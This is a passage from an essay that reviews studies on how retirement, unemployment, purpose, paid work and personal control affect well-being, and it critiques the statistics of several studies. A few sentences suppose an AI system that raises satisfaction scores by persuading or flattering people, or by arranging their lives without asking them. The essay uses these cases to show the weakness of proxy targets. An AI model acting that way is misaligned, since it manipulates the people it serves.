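Money can't explain much of this. Their incomes, adjusted for household size, rose by 6.2%, or about €74 a month, which would add roughly a hundredth of a point to satisfaction, going by the Swedish lottery results. Choosing a good moment to retire is also unlikely to explain it, because German law required many of them to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. After adjusting for changes in health, income and family, men who retired from unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than men who retired from jobs. The result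 for women was weaker, with a clear gain only among those who had also been unemployed earlier in life.

Their explanation is a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job, which unemployed people also apply to themselves. The norm doesn't apply to retired people, so an unemployed person who retires stops falling short of it without doing anything differently. This would also explain why people who retire from jobs report no change on average, since they meet the norm both before and after.

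Hetschko and colleagues go further and attribute the lasting harm of unemployment solely to the norm. They argue that a lack of routine or company can't matter much in the long run, because satisfaction recovered at retirement though neither returned. This claim is too strong, because retirement also ends the unpleasant search for work, and a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit. Life satisfaction is also the measure that depends most on what people expect of themselves, so its recovery doesn't show that routine and company do nothing for mood or memory.

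Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, tested the explanation on unemployed men in ten European countries who had not retired. They followed these men as they reached the age at which others in their country could start drawing a pension, and compared them with men whose country or birth year had a later pension age. The share with signs of depression fell by 23 percentage points, and the fall grew over the following years as more men of their age retired. The unemployed men also became more likely to describe themselves as retired, although they had no pension.

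Employed men, women and disabled men showed no such improvement. Van de Kraats and colleagues had expected this, since employed men already meet the norm and it puts less pressure on women and disabled men. They also found no sign that the result was explained by more generous benefits, the prospect of a secure pension or having more friends free during the day. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because the gap in depression between unemployed and employed men at 50 was only about 20 points. In another version of the analysis, the fall was 15 points, which is still large.

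### Better lives or lower standards?

The German retirees seem to have started judging their lives by a more lenient standard. Their lives may still have improved, because the change in standard could itself have made them better. The retirees probably did not change how they used the satisfaction scale, since people who retired from jobs gave the same answers as before, and retiring should affect both groups' use of the scale in the same way.

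On the life satisfaction theory, it did make their lives better, because they judged them to be going better. A hedonist needs evidence about feelings, and the European study provides some. Its depression scale covers twelve symptoms, including poor sleep, tearfulness and lack of enjoyment, and people don't stop crying merely because they have lowered their standards for a good life. If unemployed men feel less ashamed once their friends retire, their daily experience has improved.

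On a desire theory, the clerk is better off now that she has stopped wanting the job she never got, because she no longer has a frustrated desire. But the desire was never fulfilled, so she may be worse off than if she had found work. On an objective list that includes achievement or worthwhile aims, she has gained neither. But if the list includes respect from others or freedom from compulsory job applications, she has gained something, even though her days look the same.

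On most theories, then, these people's welfare rose, but the theories differ on whether it rose as much as it would have if they had found good work. A satisfaction score can't distinguish between the two cases. If an AI system aimed only to raise the clerk's score, and could raise it equally by helping her find work or by persuading her that nobody should expect her to work, it would have no reason to prefer helping her find work.

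### How much a satisfaction score would miss

Retirement is the hardest case for relying on satisfaction alone. Satisfaction falls after job loss, but it stays level or rises after retirement, even if people's memory is getting worse or their risk of death has gone up. Satisfaction scores seem to miss mainly these losses in health and mental ability, though, rather than a loss of purpose. Purpose falls only slightly on average after retirement, and may rise among people who retire because of pension rules.

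The measured gap is also small. Take the 3 extra deaths per 1,000 men who retire at 62, and suppose that each would otherwise have lived another 20 years at a satisfaction of 7. The average loss is

0.003 × 20 × 7 = 0.42 satisfaction-years per retiree,

out of about 140 that each man could expect. A rise in satisfaction of just 0.02 points over those 20 years would make up for it. The loss would be smaller if many of those who died were already ill, as the lung cancer deaths suggest. If the higher death rate lasted for five years instead of one, the loss would be just under 2 satisfaction-years, still far below the 14 that the steelworker lost with his job.

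## Purpose and whether it matters apart from feeling satisfied

On average, people's sense of purpose changes little when they retire. But surveys record only whether people feel that their lives have direction, and someone can do a lot of good and still feel lost. We have to separate several things that people call purpose before we can find out whether it matters apart from satisfaction.

### Feeling purposeful, having purpose, achieving and being useful

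A *sense of purpose* is only the feeling that people report, whereas *purpose* itself requires aims worth pursuing. *Achievement* is reaching such an aim through one's own effort or skill. *Being useful* means making other people better off, whether or not one intends to.

Suppose a retired man spends his days copying old telephone directories by hand because he thinks historians will need them, but libraries already hold every volume. A woman cleans hospital wards at night, which protects patients from infection, but she took the job because it was near her flat and feels that she is drifting. A chemist spends twenty years looking for a treatment and never finds one.

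| | Sense of purpose | Worthwhile aims | Achievement | Useful to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man copying directories | Strong | No | No | No |
| Hospital cleaner | Weak | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Unsuccessful chemist | Strong | Yes | No | Perhaps, if others learn from the failure |

The man copies the directories because he thinks historians need them. They don't, so we can call the copying pointless by his own standard. Many aims depend on a factual belief in this way, and we can often check the belief without imposing our own tastes.

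The cleaner is harder to classify. If she cares about keeping the wards safe, she is pursuing a worthwhile aim, even though she doesn't see it as her life's direction. If she only wants the wage, her usefulness is a by-product. In both cases she would score low on a questionnaire about life as a whole, while the copyist would score high. So if developers added sense of purpose to an AI system's target, the system could raise the copyist's score by praising his directories.

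### Purpose, satisfaction and length of life

Studies of purpose and mortality rely on people's reported sense of purpose because researchers can't easily judge whether thousands of people's aims are worthwhile. A 2016 meta-analysis of ten studies found that people with a stronger sense of purpose were less likely to die during the follow-up. Boston University's *Higher Sense of Purpose May Be Linked to Mortality Risk* describes a later study that found the link in both sexes and across racial groups, though it may be slightly stronger in women. But satisfied people also tend to live longer, so purpose might predict survival only because purposeful people are more satisfied.

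*Which Predicts Longevity Better* (Martela, Laitinen and Hakulinen, 2024) tested this with data on 5,993 Americans who were first surveyed in the mid-1990s. By the end of 2022, 1,857 of them had died. The researchers analysed purpose and life satisfaction together, so each hazard ratio below compares people who differ by one standard deviation on one measure but have the same score on the other. A ratio of 0.94 means a 6% lower death rate.

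| Adjusted for | Purpose | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, education and marriage | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The above, plus smoking, drinking, weight and chronic illness | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| The above, plus people's rating of their own health | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The top row is misleading, probably because older people tend to report less purpose and more satisfaction, and also die sooner. Once the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics, both measures predicted survival, and satisfaction was the stronger predictor. In the last row, purpose was statistically significant, but satisfaction narrowly missed significance (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.00).

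Martela and colleagues conclude that purpose is the more robust predictor, but their results better support the conclusion that each measure predicts survival independently of the other. Once they had adjusted for age and other demographic characteristics, adding health hardly changed the ratio for purpose, which gives their conclusion some support. But ratios of 0.94 and 0.95 are practically the same. Their satisfaction scale also included a rating of one's health, so adjusting for self-rated health removes part of what the scale measures.

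The purpose scale had only three statements, such as "I sometimes feel as if I've done all there is to do in life", and people's answers to them agreed poorly. Its reliability was 0.36, against 0.67 for the satisfaction scale. The two scales correlated at 0.24, and correcting for random error gives

0.24 ÷ √(0.36 × 0.67) ≈ 0.49.

This correction may overshoot, because the scale's designers deliberately chose three different statements. Even a correlation of 0.49 would mean that purpose and satisfaction share only about a quarter of their variation, so a satisfaction survey can't replace a question about purpose.

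### Illness as a cause of low purpose

A low score for purpose in life may predict death without causing it. For example, someone with undiagnosed heart failure may feel too tired to make plans, tell an interviewer that she has few goals, and die two years later. In *Why does purpose in life predict mortality in older adults?*, Sias and Turtle (2022) looked for this pattern among 6,828 Americans aged 50 and over who had answered seven questions about purpose in 2006.

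An earlier study of the same survey found that people with the lowest purpose scores died at about three times the rate of those with the highest over the next four years. Sias and Turtle repeated the analysis and extended it to twelve years. They reasoned that if purpose protects people, for instance by leading them to exercise more, the benefit should last or grow, but if illness lowers purpose, the link should fade as the people who were already ill die.

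| Adjustment for health in 2006 | Years 1–4 | Years 5–8 | Years 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any chronic disease, and difficulty with daily tasks | 2.77 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Each disease separately, plus self-rated health | 1.99 | 1.53 | Below 1 |
| Each disease separately, plus a broad measure of physical limitations | 2.21 | 1.66 | 1.28 |

These hazard ratios compare the lowest purpose group with the highest. The link faded with time, and adjusting for fuller information about people's health weakened it in the first eight years. Both results fit the idea that illness causes much of the link.

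Another possible reason for the fading is that people's sense of purpose changes, so an answer from 2006 may be a poor guide to how purposeful they felt in 2016. Self-rated health from the same interview still predicted deaths in the last four years, which counts against this explanation, though health may change more slowly than purpose. Adjusting for health can also hide a real benefit, because if purpose had already made some people fitter by 2006, the adjustment would remove that gain.

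A small protective effect also remains possible. If the lowest and highest groups were 3 SDs apart, the longer study's ratio of 0.94 per SD would imply a ratio of about 1.2 between them. Sias and Turtle can't rule that out, since their confidence interval for years 9 to 12 runs from 0.61 to 1.64. But a ratio of 1.2 is far smaller than the threefold difference that made purpose look like an easy way to lengthen lives.

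Circumstances other than illness can also lower purpose and shorten life. *Loneliness predicts mortality risk via the erosion of purpose in life* (2026) found that purpose accounted for much of the link between loneliness and mortality, and that a model in which purpose affects loneliness fitted the data less well. This is compatible with loneliness making people feel aimless, but such statistical models can't establish which came first, and poverty or an inherited tendency to depression could affect both loneliness and purpose.

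To show that purpose itself lengthens life, researchers would have to raise some people's purpose at random and follow everyone until enough had died. A standard formula for a trial with two equal groups is

deaths needed ≈ 31 ÷ (natural logarithm of the hazard ratio)².

To detect a ratio of 0.94, a trial would need to record about 8,200 deaths. In the American survey, 11% of people died in the first four years, so the trial would need about 73,000 people of similar age. It would also need a programme that raised purpose by one standard deviation without improving health or social contact in some other way. Whether purpose improves mental health is much easier to test, because researchers don't have to wait for deaths.

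### Paid work compared with the same money

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested whether work benefits people apart from the pay. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees can't legally take formal jobs. Nobody in the sample had worked in the previous two weeks, and 78% screened positive for depression.

The researchers randomly divided the camps' neighbourhoods into three groups. In one, people could work about three days a week for eight weeks at 150 taka ($1.77) a day. They walked around their neighbourhood four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all. In another group, people received the same 450 taka a week just for answering a short weekly survey. In the comparison group, people received 50 taka for the survey. A payment of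 450 taka at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

Work raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 units, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. Depression fell by 0.24 SD among the workers, compared with a 0.15 SD reduction from a year of group counselling for Rohingya mothers. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, whose results people can't easily fake to please an employer.

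Life satisfaction rose clearly in both groups, and it was the only part of the index on which work did not clearly beat cash. An AI system that judged the two schemes by satisfaction alone would have found little reason to offer work, although work reduced depression and stress far more than cash did. This is stronger evidence against relying on satisfaction than anything in the retirement studies, because work was assigned at random and both groups received the same money.

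After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing (66% in the published abstract). Those who agreed could instead answer a brief survey for 200 taka, almost half a normal week's pay. Even then, 55% of all the workers preferred the unpaid work. The offer was real, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra week completed it.

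Some workers may have hoped that the work would lead to another job. To test this, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate that might impress employers, but the certificate had no effect on workers' well-being. Six weeks after the programme ended, former workers were no more likely than cash recipients to expect work.

It is less clear that *purpose* produced the benefit. The workers heard that their records would help aid organisations plan services, but no group did the same work believing it was useless. The researchers found little sign that serving the community mattered. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Workers rated themselves 0.17 SD higher on this than cash recipients, and men accounted for almost all of the difference. Men felt more valuable when they worked and somewhat less valuable when they received only cash, while women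 felt more valuable in both groups.

Being useful to particular people may therefore matter more than having a grand aim. But without this job, people often faced hours of enforced idleness, and the work was light, part-time and brief. The payroll clerk has more ways to fill her week, so she might gain less from a similar job.

### Jahoda and Fryer on why work helps

The refugee experiment is relevant to an older dispute about unemployment. In the 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. One woman there, whom Hussam and colleagues quote, wanted her factory job back for more than the wages, because she hardly felt alive when shut up at home alone.

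Jahoda later argued that people take jobs for the pay but also get benefits that nobody designed the job to provide. She listed five:

- a structure for the day
- contact with people outside the family
- a share in collective goals
- status and identity
- regular activity

On her account, unemployed people suffer largely because they lose these.

The psychologist David Fryer replied that Jahoda's view makes people seem too passive, as though they needed an employer to organise their lives. He thought people naturally plan and act for themselves, and that unemployment harms them mainly because poverty and insecurity prevent them from doing so. A support scheme should provide something like a job if Jahoda is right, but a secure income and freedom from official supervision should provide most of the benefit if Fryer is.

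| What each account predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Work helps even if income stays the same (Jahoda) | Refugees gained much more from work than from equal cash | None in this experiment |
| A structured day helps (Jahoda) | None clear | Giving some refugee workers a calendar of their workdays made no difference |
| Company helps (Jahoda) | Workers had slightly more conversations | The increase could be due to chance and came on days off |
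| Status helps (Jahoda) | Male workers felt more valuable to their families; unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired | Workers' standing in the wider community barely changed |
| Money and control matter most (Fryer) | Financial strain was the strongest predictor of well-being among unemployed Australians | Cash alone did little for the refugees' mental health |

The calendar is a weak test of structure, because all the workers had tasks at set times whether or not they received a calendar. The cash is also a weak test of Fryer's view, because eight weeks of small payments don't give anyone a secure future, least of all a refugee who can't legally work or travel freely. The workers did come to feel more secure and more in control of events, which fits Fryer's emphasis on control, but these gains came through a job.

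On balance, Jahoda seems right that work provides more than money, and status is the best supported of the benefits she lists. Fryer's account fits the Australian results better, and a person who can't pay the rent is unlikely to recover just because her day has more structure. The two accounts are compatible, since low income and loss of status can both harm the same person.

### Volunteering and public jobs

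If work helps people through its side benefits, they might get those benefits without an ordinary job. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) says a common reply to fears about automation is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on retired people supports this. They report that volunteering and similar activities help protect retirees from mental decline and loss of purpose. But people who are healthy and already have plans are more likely to volunteer, so comparing volunteers with others has the same problem as comparing purposeful people with aimless ones. The refugees' unpaid week was in effect volunteering. Their readiness to do it shows that people may want such work when they have few alternatives, but it doesn't show that the week improved their health.

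Public jobs are another substitute. Earlier trials of employment programmes found psychological benefits, but Hussam and colleagues point out that those trials couldn't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the wages. Chan and colleagues discuss the Gulf states, most of which employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector in 2001. In the United Arab Emirates the share reached 90%. They conclude that such jobs can sustain high well-being but make people dependent on the state and unwilling to accept ordinary wages. The Gulf jobs were well paid, so they can't show whether a modestly paid public job would help someone more than the same money without the job.

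Much would depend on whether anyone needed the payroll clerk's work. A scheme that invented paperwork to keep her busy might give her a timetable and colleagues, and even a sense of purpose if she never found out the work was invented, but it would not make her useful.

### How much pay would persuade people to stop working

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and classified workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. One third were motivated by the work itself, including its purpose, what they learned and what they contributed to society. Another 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for companionship and 17% for recognition. These proportions were similar across income levels and types of job, so attachment to work is not limited to people with interesting careers.

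He also asked what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave. One fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of their salary. The share was 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners.

But most people would quit their job if they kept receiving their full salary, and many would accept less. The median worker would leave for 70% of salary if motivated mainly by pay, and for 80% if motivated by the work itself. So even in the group most attached to their work, the typical person would give up a fifth of their pay to be free of the job. For most workers, then, the benefits of a job besides pay don't seem to outweigh its burdens.

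What people say they value also only weakly predicts what they would accept. Nearly one in four workers motivated by the work itself refused every offer, only slightly more than the one in five among all workers. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, workers motivated by the work itself asked for only about 2 percentage points more of their salary than those motivated by pay. The difference was 5 to 6 points when he accounted for those who refused every offer.

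All the offers were hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would feel after a year at home. Leaving a job also doesn't mean giving up purpose. Workers attached to their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had the income but could no longer do their current work. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), an American survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. But people can get purpose from a job and still think they would find it elsewhere if they could afford to. In the same survey, 81% called paid work that important to their role in their family, which fits what the refugees reported.

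### How automation could lower the value of a job before removing it

In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that a machine, even if nobody uses it, can make work less meaningful. In his model, workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own work makes. When a machine can do the task, the work is just as useful, but the worker makes less of a difference because the result no longer depends on them.

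In a simplified example with invented numbers, a clerk could earn €600 a week in a job that means nothing to her, but she would keep a theatre's books for €500 because she values the usefulness of the work at €40 a week and the theatre's dependence on her at €60. Software that could do the job equally well would cost €530 a week to run, so the theatre employs her.

Then she realises that the theatre no longer needs her in particular, because a developer has demonstrated the software in public. The €60 disappears. She now wants €560 to stay, so the software becomes cheaper than keeping her.

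| | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest wage she would accept | €500 | €560 |
| Cost of running the software | €530 | €530 |
| Cheaper option for the theatre | The clerk | The software |
| Most the developer could charge for a licence | Nothing | €30 |

The developer can now sell the software even though it has not improved, and the theatre's books cost more to produce than before. In an earlier abstract, Gans calls this a "meaning externality", where an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. If the theatre kept her and her contract fixed her pay at a higher level, she would bear the loss herself, and it would not show up in employment figures or on her payslip.

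This is a model of what could happen, not evidence that it does. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) cites a study of twenty European countries in which the average increase in industrial robots between 2005 and 2020, 389%, was associated with a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. The loss is small relative to the increase, and the study concerns robots that firms had already installed. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that AI may be especially able to do the tasks workers associate with happiness and agency, which would make the problem worse if Gans is right.

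But most employees already know that a colleague could replace them, and many still find their work meaningful. In the model, the loss is large only for people who were hard to replace before the machine arrived. Others may care mainly that the work gets done, or that they do it well.

Theories of welfare also differ on what the clerk loses and when. A hedonist counts the loss from the moment she hears about the software and feels worse. If making a difference is good in itself, she loses something as soon as the theatre could use the software instead of her, even if she never hears of it. If only being useful counts, she loses nothing while she has the job, because she still keeps the theatre's accounts as accurately as before.

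## Agency and the difference between chosen and imposed change

The clerk now keeps her job only as long as the theatre prefers her to a machine. Whether she has lost any agency depends on which of several abilities we mean by "agency".

### Options, choices, feelings and secure power

Agency, the ability to shape one's own life, has at least four elements. A person *has options* if more than one course of action is really open to her. She *chooses for herself* if her own decision determines which one she takes. She *feels in control* if she believes that what happens depends on her. She has *secure power* if nobody else can take her options away at will.

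Suppose the clerk freely asks a wise adviser to make every decision for her, down to what she eats, and can dismiss him whenever she likes. Her cousin lives in his brother's house on a generous allowance. The brother never interferes, but he could evict him at any time.

| | Clerk with her adviser | Cousin in his brother's house |
|---|---|---|
| Has options | Yes | Yes, while the brother stays generous |
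| Chooses for herself or himself | Only in hiring and keeping the adviser | Yes |
| Feels in control | Perhaps | Probably |
| Has secure power | Yes, if she could still manage without him | No |

The clerk has given up very little if agency only requires having the final say. But after ten years of making no decisions, she may have forgotten how to make them, and her right to dismiss the adviser may then be of little use. The cousin makes all his own decisions and may never face any interference. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would still call him unfree, because another man could interfere whenever he chose.

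Feeling in control is a poor guide to the other three. In a small randomised trial, *Attributional retraining*, older patients at a day hospital watched a video that encouraged them to see their inactivity as something they could change. They then felt less helpless and more in control of their health than patients who had not seen it. The video gave them no new options. It may have led some to use options they already had, which would be a real gain, but their answers about control can't show whether it did.

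### What Chan and colleagues compared

The review by Chan and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find out whether agency explains how people fare without ordinary jobs. It compares unemployed people, lottery winners, retirees, citizens of Gulf states and financially dependent spouses, using studies from OECD countries, China, India and the Gulf.

Chan and colleagues searched academic databases without a fixed protocol, traced citations from well-known studies, looked for gaps and searched again. They gave priority to meta-analyses, experiments and studies that follow people over time, and they acknowledge that the selection reflects their own judgement. That is reasonable for such a wide question, but agreement among the studies they cite may partly reflect which ones they chose.

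They conclude that three things determine how well people live without paid work: agency and choice, other sources of the benefits of work, and social conditions such as norms and safety nets. They also conclude that a universal basic income would fall well short of what people need. Their evidence for this is indirect because they excluded basic-income trials, partly on the grounds that most participants had jobs and still needed to work.

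Unemployed people are much less satisfied than workers, while most retirees are about as satisfied as they were before they retired. Chan and colleagues propose that a major reason for this difference is that unemployment is involuntary by definition, whereas people often choose to retire. But the two groups also differ in age, income security and what others expect of them. A better test is to compare retirees who chose to stop working with retirees who did not.

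### Retirees who felt forced out

Chan and colleagues report that 20 to 30% of workers see their retirement as forced. *Predictors of perceptions of involuntary retirement* (2005), an American study, puts the figure at nearly one third. MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) found 28% among 2,080 recent retirees in *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data*. Marabini, Henkens and van Solinge (2026) report estimates from 10 to 40% in *Involuntary retirement and organizational climates*. In their own Dutch data, the most common reason for involuntary retirement was reaching the age at which collective agreements normally end a worker's contract.

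*The Impact of Voluntary and Involuntary Retirement on Mental Health* (Mosca and Barrett, 2014) followed 2,373 employed people in Ireland, nearly all over 50, for about two years. It measured depression on a scale from 0 to 60, where 16 or more suggests a clinical problem, and adjusted for bereavement, new illnesses, worsening health and changes in income.

| Group | People | Average change in depression score | Adjusted difference from people still working |
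|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | 2,129 | −0.38 | – |
| Retired voluntarily | 192 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| Forced to retire | 30 | +1.85 | +2.21 |
| Retired because of ill health | 22 | +3.04 | +2.58 |

Mosca and Barrett conclude that forced retirement harms mental health and voluntary retirement has no effect. Their results fit that conclusion, but 30 people are too few to establish it, and the result for forced retirement is significant only at the 10% level. The argument about choice depends on the gap between forced and voluntary retirees, which is about 1.5 points. Based on the published figures, the gap has a standard error of roughly 1.4, so chance could easily have produced it.

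Voluntary and forced retirement are also hard to define. Mosca and Barrett count retirement because of a relative's illness as voluntary, while Chan and colleagues give caregiving obligations as an example of forced retirement. A daughter who leaves her job to nurse her father has made a decision, but she may have felt she had no acceptable alternative.

In a larger and longer Swedish study, *Retirement as risk or relief?* (2025), Hansson, Berg and colleagues surveyed 5,913 people born between 1949 and 1955 and contacted them every year until 2023. About 66% of retirees said they had chosen the timing freely, 28% said they had been partly forced, and 6% said they had no choice. The usual estimate that 20 to 30% of people retire involuntarily may therefore include many who had some say.

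Life satisfaction was 0.44 SD lower with each step on this three-step scale from free choice to no choice. But most of that gap already existed while people were still working, and it widened by only about 0.12 SD per step between work and full retirement. Comparing forced and voluntary retirees only after they stop work therefore greatly overstates the effect of being forced to retire.

The timing of retirement may matter too. Among people who retired at 61, even those forced out often seemed relieved to leave work they could no longer manage. Among people forced out at 69, depressive symptoms rose by about a third of a standard deviation. These late retirees had mostly been healthy enough to carry on, so illness is less likely to explain the rise. However, Hansson and colleagues found no statistically clear evidence that the effect of being forced out depends on age.

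### Health, money and hindsight

Poor health is the most obvious alternative explanation. Marabini and colleagues cite research in which people who had permanently retired because of a health condition were eight times as likely to call their retirement involuntary. Illness could cause both the retirement and the low mood. Chan and colleagues report that voluntary retirees are in better physical and mental health even after adjusting for earlier health, income and type of job, but surveys rarely record exactly how ill someone was.

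Money and background also differ between the groups. *Depressive Symptomatology in Early Retirees Associated With Reason for Retirement*, a German study, points out that people need savings to choose early retirement. *A View of Older Adults' Demographic, Health, and Economic Profiles* (Tavares and Cohen, 2019) found that, among 9,409 retired Americans, involuntary retirees were more likely to be divorced or separated, to have less education and to belong to an ethnic minority. Lost income does not seem to explain the Irish results, since people whose income had fallen did not become more depressed than others. But Mosca and Barrett recorded only whether income had fallen, so someone who lost 5% of their income counted the same as someone who lost half.

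In *Mental health around retirement*, Vo and Phu-Duyen (2023) followed the same people over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as schooling. Depression fell most among people who had retired to enjoy life or be with their families. It fell about a third as much among those who had retired because they qualified for a pension or received an offer, and it rose among those who had retired because of bad circumstances. This supports the view that the reason for retiring matters, though the bad circumstances could have lowered people's mood whether or not they retired.

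Hindsight is harder to deal with, because researchers usually learn whether a retirement was forced by asking the retiree afterwards. Someone who is bored and lonely at home may feel that her employer pushed her out, while a contented colleague who left under the same pressure may remember choosing to leave. In the Swedish study, about a third of the variation in these answers came from the same people answering differently in different years. Some of this is random error, and the number of answer options also changed during the study. But Hansson and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the years, so a bad retirement could have affected how they classified the decision to retire.

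Together, these studies make it likely that being forced to retire does some harm of its own, though probably much less than the raw difference between forced and voluntary retirees suggests.

### Getting what one wants without choosing it

If choice matters, having to keep working should also lower people's well-being. Steiber and Kohli distinguish involuntary retirement, which comes earlier than a person wants, from involuntary work, which continues longer than they want. They criticise economists for assuming that people's behaviour reveals their preferences, since a man who works until 67 may have wanted to stop at 60. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe*, a systematic review, describes research by Sohier in which people who felt forced to extend their careers had lower well-being while they kept working. Their satisfaction rose when they retired but stayed below that of people who had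 retired voluntarily.

Chan and colleagues add a study of mothers, in which well-being depended mainly on whether their employment matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even worse than those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

An unhappy mother may wish for whichever life she doesn't have, so unhappiness could cause the mismatch. The study also measures whether a mother has the arrangement she wants, which she can have without choosing it. A woman who wants to stay at home would count as well matched even if her husband would never allow her to take a job. These results are therefore better evidence that satisfying people's desires matters than that agency does. An AI system could produce the same match by guessing what each mother wants and arranging it without asking her.

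### Choice or the norm about work

Hetschko and colleagues followed unemployed Germans into retirement and found that they became more satisfied, although many had no choice about retiring. They probably became more satisfied because nobody expected them to have a job any longer. This finding is some of the best evidence against choice as the main explanation.

Chan and colleagues cite other findings consistent with this. In a British study, unemployment did less harm to people whose partners, or many others of the same sex in their region, were also unemployed. Losing a job is no more voluntary when others nearby have lost theirs, and finding another is probably harder. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger norm that people should work.

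The harm also varies with material security. Chan and colleagues describe a study of people who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed. Depression rose almost four times as much among the Americans as among the Europeans, though neither group had chosen to lose their jobs. Savings protected the Americans but made no detectable difference in Europe, which suggests that European safety nets provided some of the same protection, though the two places also differ in their attitudes to employment.

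On this evidence, choice looks like one influence among several. That doesn't refute the review as a whole, because Chan and colleagues include norms and safety nets among their three factors. Choice seems to explain part of the difference between forced and voluntary retirees, and probably less of the much larger difference between retirees and the unemployed.

The distinction affects what a support scheme should do. If the payroll clerk's only problem were a lack of choice, her scheme could solve it by letting her choose from several courses. But if she is ashamed of having no job, she may be just as miserable after choosing a course freely, because she would still be unemployed.

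### Plants and visits in the 1970s

Experiments can test the effects of control without relying on how people remember their decisions. In the most famous one, reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether residents of a Connecticut nursing home were frail partly because they had so few decisions to make.

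The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered each of them a plant to look after, and let them make some choices of their own. On another floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses looked after the plants. The World Database of Happiness records that 45 residents took part in the assessments, about half of those eligible. The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active and reported greater well-being.

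Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that fewer of these residents had died. The psychologist Christopher Green gives the figures in a 2014 message to other psychology teachers.

| | Died | Survived | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsibility | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| Comparison floor | 13 | 31 | 30% |

Rodin and Langer miscalculated the statistical significance of the halving in deaths, which would be an extraordinary effect for a short talk and a plant. Green (2014) explains that the correction raised the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance to about 8%, above the usual limit of 5%. His own calculation with a more common test gave a similar result. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* quotes the published correction, which calls the outcome "only marginally significant" and asks for more caution. It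 also reports the psychologist James Coyne's finding that other scholars had cited the plant study 848 times and the correction six times.

The design is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors, not individual residents, to the two treatments. With one floor in each group, the effect of responsibility cannot be separated from the effect of living on that floor. A kinder nurse or a winter flu outbreak on one floor would affect every resident there, and a calculation that treats the 91 residents as independent cannot correct for that.

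Even a trial that assigned residents individually would need to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 people in each group. They would need far more people to detect a smaller, more plausible effect.

The psychologist Richard Schulz published another experiment in the same year. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups. People in one group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, people in another only knew when to expect them, and people in the third got the same number of visits at random times. The fourth group had no visitors. The residents who controlled their visits did better than those with random visits or none, but so did the residents who knew when to expect them. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having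 something to look forward to.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents over the next three and a half years and found no lasting benefit. The people who had gained from the visits declined sharply after the students stopped coming, while the others stayed about the same. Groups of ten are far too small to compare death rates or to be sure of the decline. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of giving people control that depends on someone else continuing to provide it.

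### Later research on control

*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined 18 studies of people in care homes. Residents who felt more autonomy also tended to have greater well-being, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation was 0.28 for physical well-being alone. Residents who felt more controlled by others tended to have lower well-being, but this link was weaker, at −0.16.

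These correlations are much better established than the Connecticut finding about deaths, but they don't show that autonomy makes residents healthier. Staff may leave more decisions to residents who are already well. Some of the studies also used broad measures of autonomy that include feeling capable and close to other people, so part of the link may come from friendship. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, one that reduced residents' anxiety and one that increased their physical activity. These results are encouraging, but neither comes close to showing that control prolongs life.

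*The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites a nursing home where adverse health events fell after managers made the building and routines more homelike and let residents direct more of their own care. Because these changes happened together, better surroundings or more attentive staff could explain the improvement just as well as residents' greater control. There is now reasonable evidence that residents feel better when they have more say, but still no good experimental evidence that it makes them live longer.

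### Living on someone else's money

These studies all concern options, choices or feelings of control. Research on people who depend on someone else for money comes closer to the cousin's problem, because these people lack secure power.

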